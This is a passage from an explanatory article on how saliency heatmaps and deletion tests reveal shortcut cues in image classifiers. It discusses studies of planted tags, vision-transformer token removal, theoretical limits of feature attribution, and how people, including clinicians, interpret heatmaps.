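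If the map's region is no better than the 19 random ones, it will still move the embedding furthest in about one photograph in 20, or ten out of 200. Suppose it does so in 60, well above chance, but the central region also beats the random ones in 55. Then the network depends on the highlighted regions, but the map is hardly more useful than guessing the middle of the picture. Repeating the deletion with the average colour instead of a blur is a useful check, since a result that holds for only one kind of filling may come from the filling.

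## Finding known shortcuts, and what viewers learn

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data for the wrong reason, such as a hospital's tag on the X-rays of its sickest patients. A network that relies on one can do well on test images from the same collection and then fail on images from elsewhere. Researchers also call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains, Hans responded to the questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

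### A tag in the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The researchers drew heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that BiLRP extends to pairs of images. The neural network's map highlighted a horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, on a small tag crediting the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

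The heatmap suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, and they confirmed this by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened that classifier's "horse" decision but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped all the maps of a class by similarity and examined the groups. This exposed a shortcut they had missed by eye. They had padded the photographs to make them square, and the neural network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the borders. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

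### Suspected and unsuspected cues

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts to test how reliably explanations reveal them. They used hand X-rays sorted by age group, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each case they altered the training images of one class by adding a text tag or a pair of vertical stripes, or by blurring the background.

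To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and healthy if fewer than 10% did for any cue and class.

They tried four gradient-based maps, including SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image. They also tried TCAV, which uses a linear probe to measure how strongly a class score responds to a chosen concept, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They didn't try channel-averaged maps or class activation maps.

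When a faulty network processes a tagged image, the ideal map highlights only the tag. The table shows the structural similarity between the real maps and this ideal, for faulty networks and for healthy networks that ignored the tag.

| | Hands, faulty | Hands, healthy | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
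| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The faulty networks' maps highlighted the tag, but the healthy networks' maps often did too. On dogs, the healthy network's gradient map was even closer than the faulty network's to the ideal map for a faulty network. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't prove that a network uses a shortcut, but it is a good reason to cut the tag out and run the network again.

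Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at images without it. On those images, maps from the faulty and healthy networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. By their rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most of the maps differed. But two healthy networks might differ as much, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

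A user who suspects a cue can confirm it by choosing images that contain it and drawing the map for the class it predicts. If the user doesn't already suspect the cue, they have to come across such an image by chance. With tags on a fifth of the horse pictures, maps drawn for 20 random horse pictures would include at least one picture with a tag 99% of the time. If only one picture in 100 had the tag, the chance would be 18%.

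Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| | Healthy, no warning | Healthy, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
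| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. SmoothGrad seems to have raised some doubts, since the faulty classifier scored a point lower than the healthy one, but its score of 3 is the middle of the scale. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure how well explanations expose unknown cues, and argues that some explanations may do this effectively.

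### A cue with no location

None of the maps worked well for the blurred background, and TCAV failed to detect it even when the researchers tested for blur directly. Because the blur was in one area, a map could have highlighted the right place, but a viewer still couldn't tell from this whether the network relied on the grass, its colour or its lack of sharpness.

A cue that covers the whole image, such as a yellow tint, has no location to highlight. Suppose the toy grid has a fourth channel that is 5 everywhere in tinted photographs and 0 everywhere in others, and the "dog" score is the sum of the averages of channels 2 and 4.

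| | Map without tint | Map with tint | Either map, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 6 | 0.33 |
| *c* | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| *d* | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Average (score) | 1 | 6 | |

The tint supplies five sixths of the score, but the two heatmaps are identical once each is stretched to its own range. A common colour scale would make the tinted map brighter all over, but that would only help a viewer who had an untinted copy for comparison. Real networks don't respond this evenly, so a tint might leave some pattern on the map, but a viewer would have little reason to connect that pattern with the tint. It is much easier to find the shortcut by tinting other photographs and counting how many the network then labels "dog".

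### Removing one token at a time

Deletion tests on convolutional networks have to fill the hole with something, but a vision transformer can simply run with fewer patch tokens. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use this to look for shortcuts. They run the network on all 196 patches, then 196 more times with a different patch missing each time. The influence of patch $k$ is the fall in the probability of the correct class:

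$$\Delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k} .$$

They then compare patches inside and outside a hand-drawn box around the object. The maximum score is the largest influence outside the box divided by the largest inside, and the average score is the mean influence outside divided by the mean inside. A score above 1 suggests that the network relied more on the surroundings than on the object.

They tested three transformers of the same size on ImageNet: a supervised one, DINO, and MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches. They left out 11,221 pictures in which the box covered more than 160 patches. The table gives the mean scores for 26,317 pictures that all three models classified correctly and 12,458 that at least one got wrong.

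| | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score, all correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Maximum score, some wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average score, all correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average score, some wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

DINO relied least on the surroundings. Kang and colleagues also conclude that the models generally rely more on irrelevant features in pictures they misclassify, but the table only partly supports this. In two of the three models, the average score was lower for misclassified pictures. The supervised model's maximum score was higher for them only when the object covered 80 patches or fewer.

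In some pictures the most influential patches lay on a watermark, and in some mammograms they lay on fat tissue outside the breast. But the classes with the highest maximum scores included space bars, ping-pong balls and ice-hockey pucks, and their small size partly explains this. If an object covers one of 196 patches and influence is spread at random, the most influential patch will be outside the object's box in 195 pictures out of 196. The rest of a keyboard is also reasonable evidence that a picture contains a space bar.

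Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure reliance on anything outside the box, spurious or not, and that they haven't checked the scores against known shortcuts. Planted tags like those of Adebayo and colleagues would make a good test.

Removing one patch at a time can also miss a cue that appears more than once. If a picture has two watermarks and either is enough to trigger the network's response, removing one changes nothing, so both get an influence of zero. A tint can be missed in the same way, because it is still present in the other 195 patches.

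Since 196 extra runs per picture take a lot of computation, Kang and colleagues tried computing the scores from attention maps, which need only one run. For correctly classified pictures, the average scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.81 in DINO, but only 0.33 in MAE and 0.23 in the supervised model. They advise using attention maps only as qualitative illustrations, because tokens mix with one another and some models have outlier tokens.

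Grad-CAM was a worse substitute, with correlations below 0.1 for the same scores. Masking Grad-CAM's top 20 patches lowered the supervised model's confidence by 0.11, compared with 0.20 for the 20 most influential patches. That comparison favours the token method because it chooses patches by how much removing them lowers confidence.

### A limit on attribution methods

Better methods might seem to be the answer, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of them can't guarantee correct answers about what a network depends on. The theorem covers methods that give each input feature, such as a pixel, a number, and that meet two conditions:

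- **Completeness:** the numbers add up to the difference between the network's output for this image and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image.
- **Linearity:** if a model simply adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's number depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

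An image with a single pixel shows the problem. If the pixel's value is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness fixes the pixel's attribution at $f(1)-f(0)$, however $f$ behaves between 0 and 1. Each of the three models in the table consists of straight lines that join the given points and continue past 1.

| | $f(0)$ | $f(0.5)$ | $f(1)$ | Pixel's number | Effect of a slightly higher pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
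| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| Model C | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

The theorem extends this to many features. For any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, a rich enough class of models contains a model with both. A user who knows only the attribution can't be sure of predicting better than random guessing whether a small change to the feature would affect the output. "Rich enough" essentially means the class includes functions made of linear pieces, which ordinary ReLU networks can represent. The baseline must also include values outside the range of changes in question.

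This rules out a guarantee for every model in the class, but the attributions for a particular trained network may still be right, and knowing more about the network can help. In a linear model, for example, the usual methods give the right answer. A class activation map also still splits the class score exactly, because the score is linear in the last feature grid.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on three image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients and SmoothGrad all performed close to random guessing. But the tests were about single pixels, which usually have little effect on their own. People read heatmaps by region, so this is a harsher test than normal use.

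*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for correlated features. If equally good models can rely on different features, no ranking of the features can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. The probes that relied on a dog's head or its tail had the same problem.

Direct testing avoids the theorem because it uses the network's outputs instead of an attribution. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as a feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature changes by up to $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ random trials never raise a false alarm and detect the effect with probability at least

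$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five trials give 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, and a similar test of a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000. Testing only what happens when a whole tag disappears takes far fewer runs, just two per picture, but the user must already suspect the tag.

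### What people learn from heatmaps

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, on 950 online participants. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw four predictions with their explanations and chose the right one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM, in percent.

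| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, believed the prediction | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| Birds, chose the right class | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| ImageNet, believed the prediction | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet, chose the right class | 51.2 | 30.0 |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions too. They could often pick out the right class when the network had chosen it, but did little better than guessing when the network was wrong. Their confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the heatmap matched the object's location.

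People still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a network without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) had more encouraging results. Its 1,150 participants studied a network's answers to example pictures, with or without heatmaps, then predicted its answers to new pictures without heatmaps. This tests whether people have learned a rule they can apply elsewhere. One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, another classified leaves, and a third classified ImageNet pictures, half of which it got wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last of three sessions. The control group saw maps of what stands out in a picture, which contain no information about the network.

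| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Control map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |

Grad-CAM helped a lot with the husky network, whose shortcut was visible and had a clear location. Every picture also had a background, so participants didn't have to find the cue by chance. This may explain why they did better than the people in Adebayo and colleagues' study. When Colin and colleagues combined the three sessions on ImageNet, none of the six methods tested helped more than having no map. Standard measures of faithfulness also didn't predict which maps would help people.

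### Heatmaps in front of clinicians

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or about 29 more correct images per reader, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they always used the maps on the second reading, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same scans again. Having half the readers start with the maps would help separate the two effects.

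The maps also overlapped well with the radiologists' outlines of the lesions, scoring 0.72 out of 1. This overlap is evidence of the maps' plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a classifier for chest X-rays. They rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average, and found that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest and 9% highlighted artefacts in the image. The network had classified all 100 X-rays correctly, so accuracy alone would not have drawn attention to those nine. Removing the artefacts and running the network again would test whether it relied on them, as the same test did for the horse tag.
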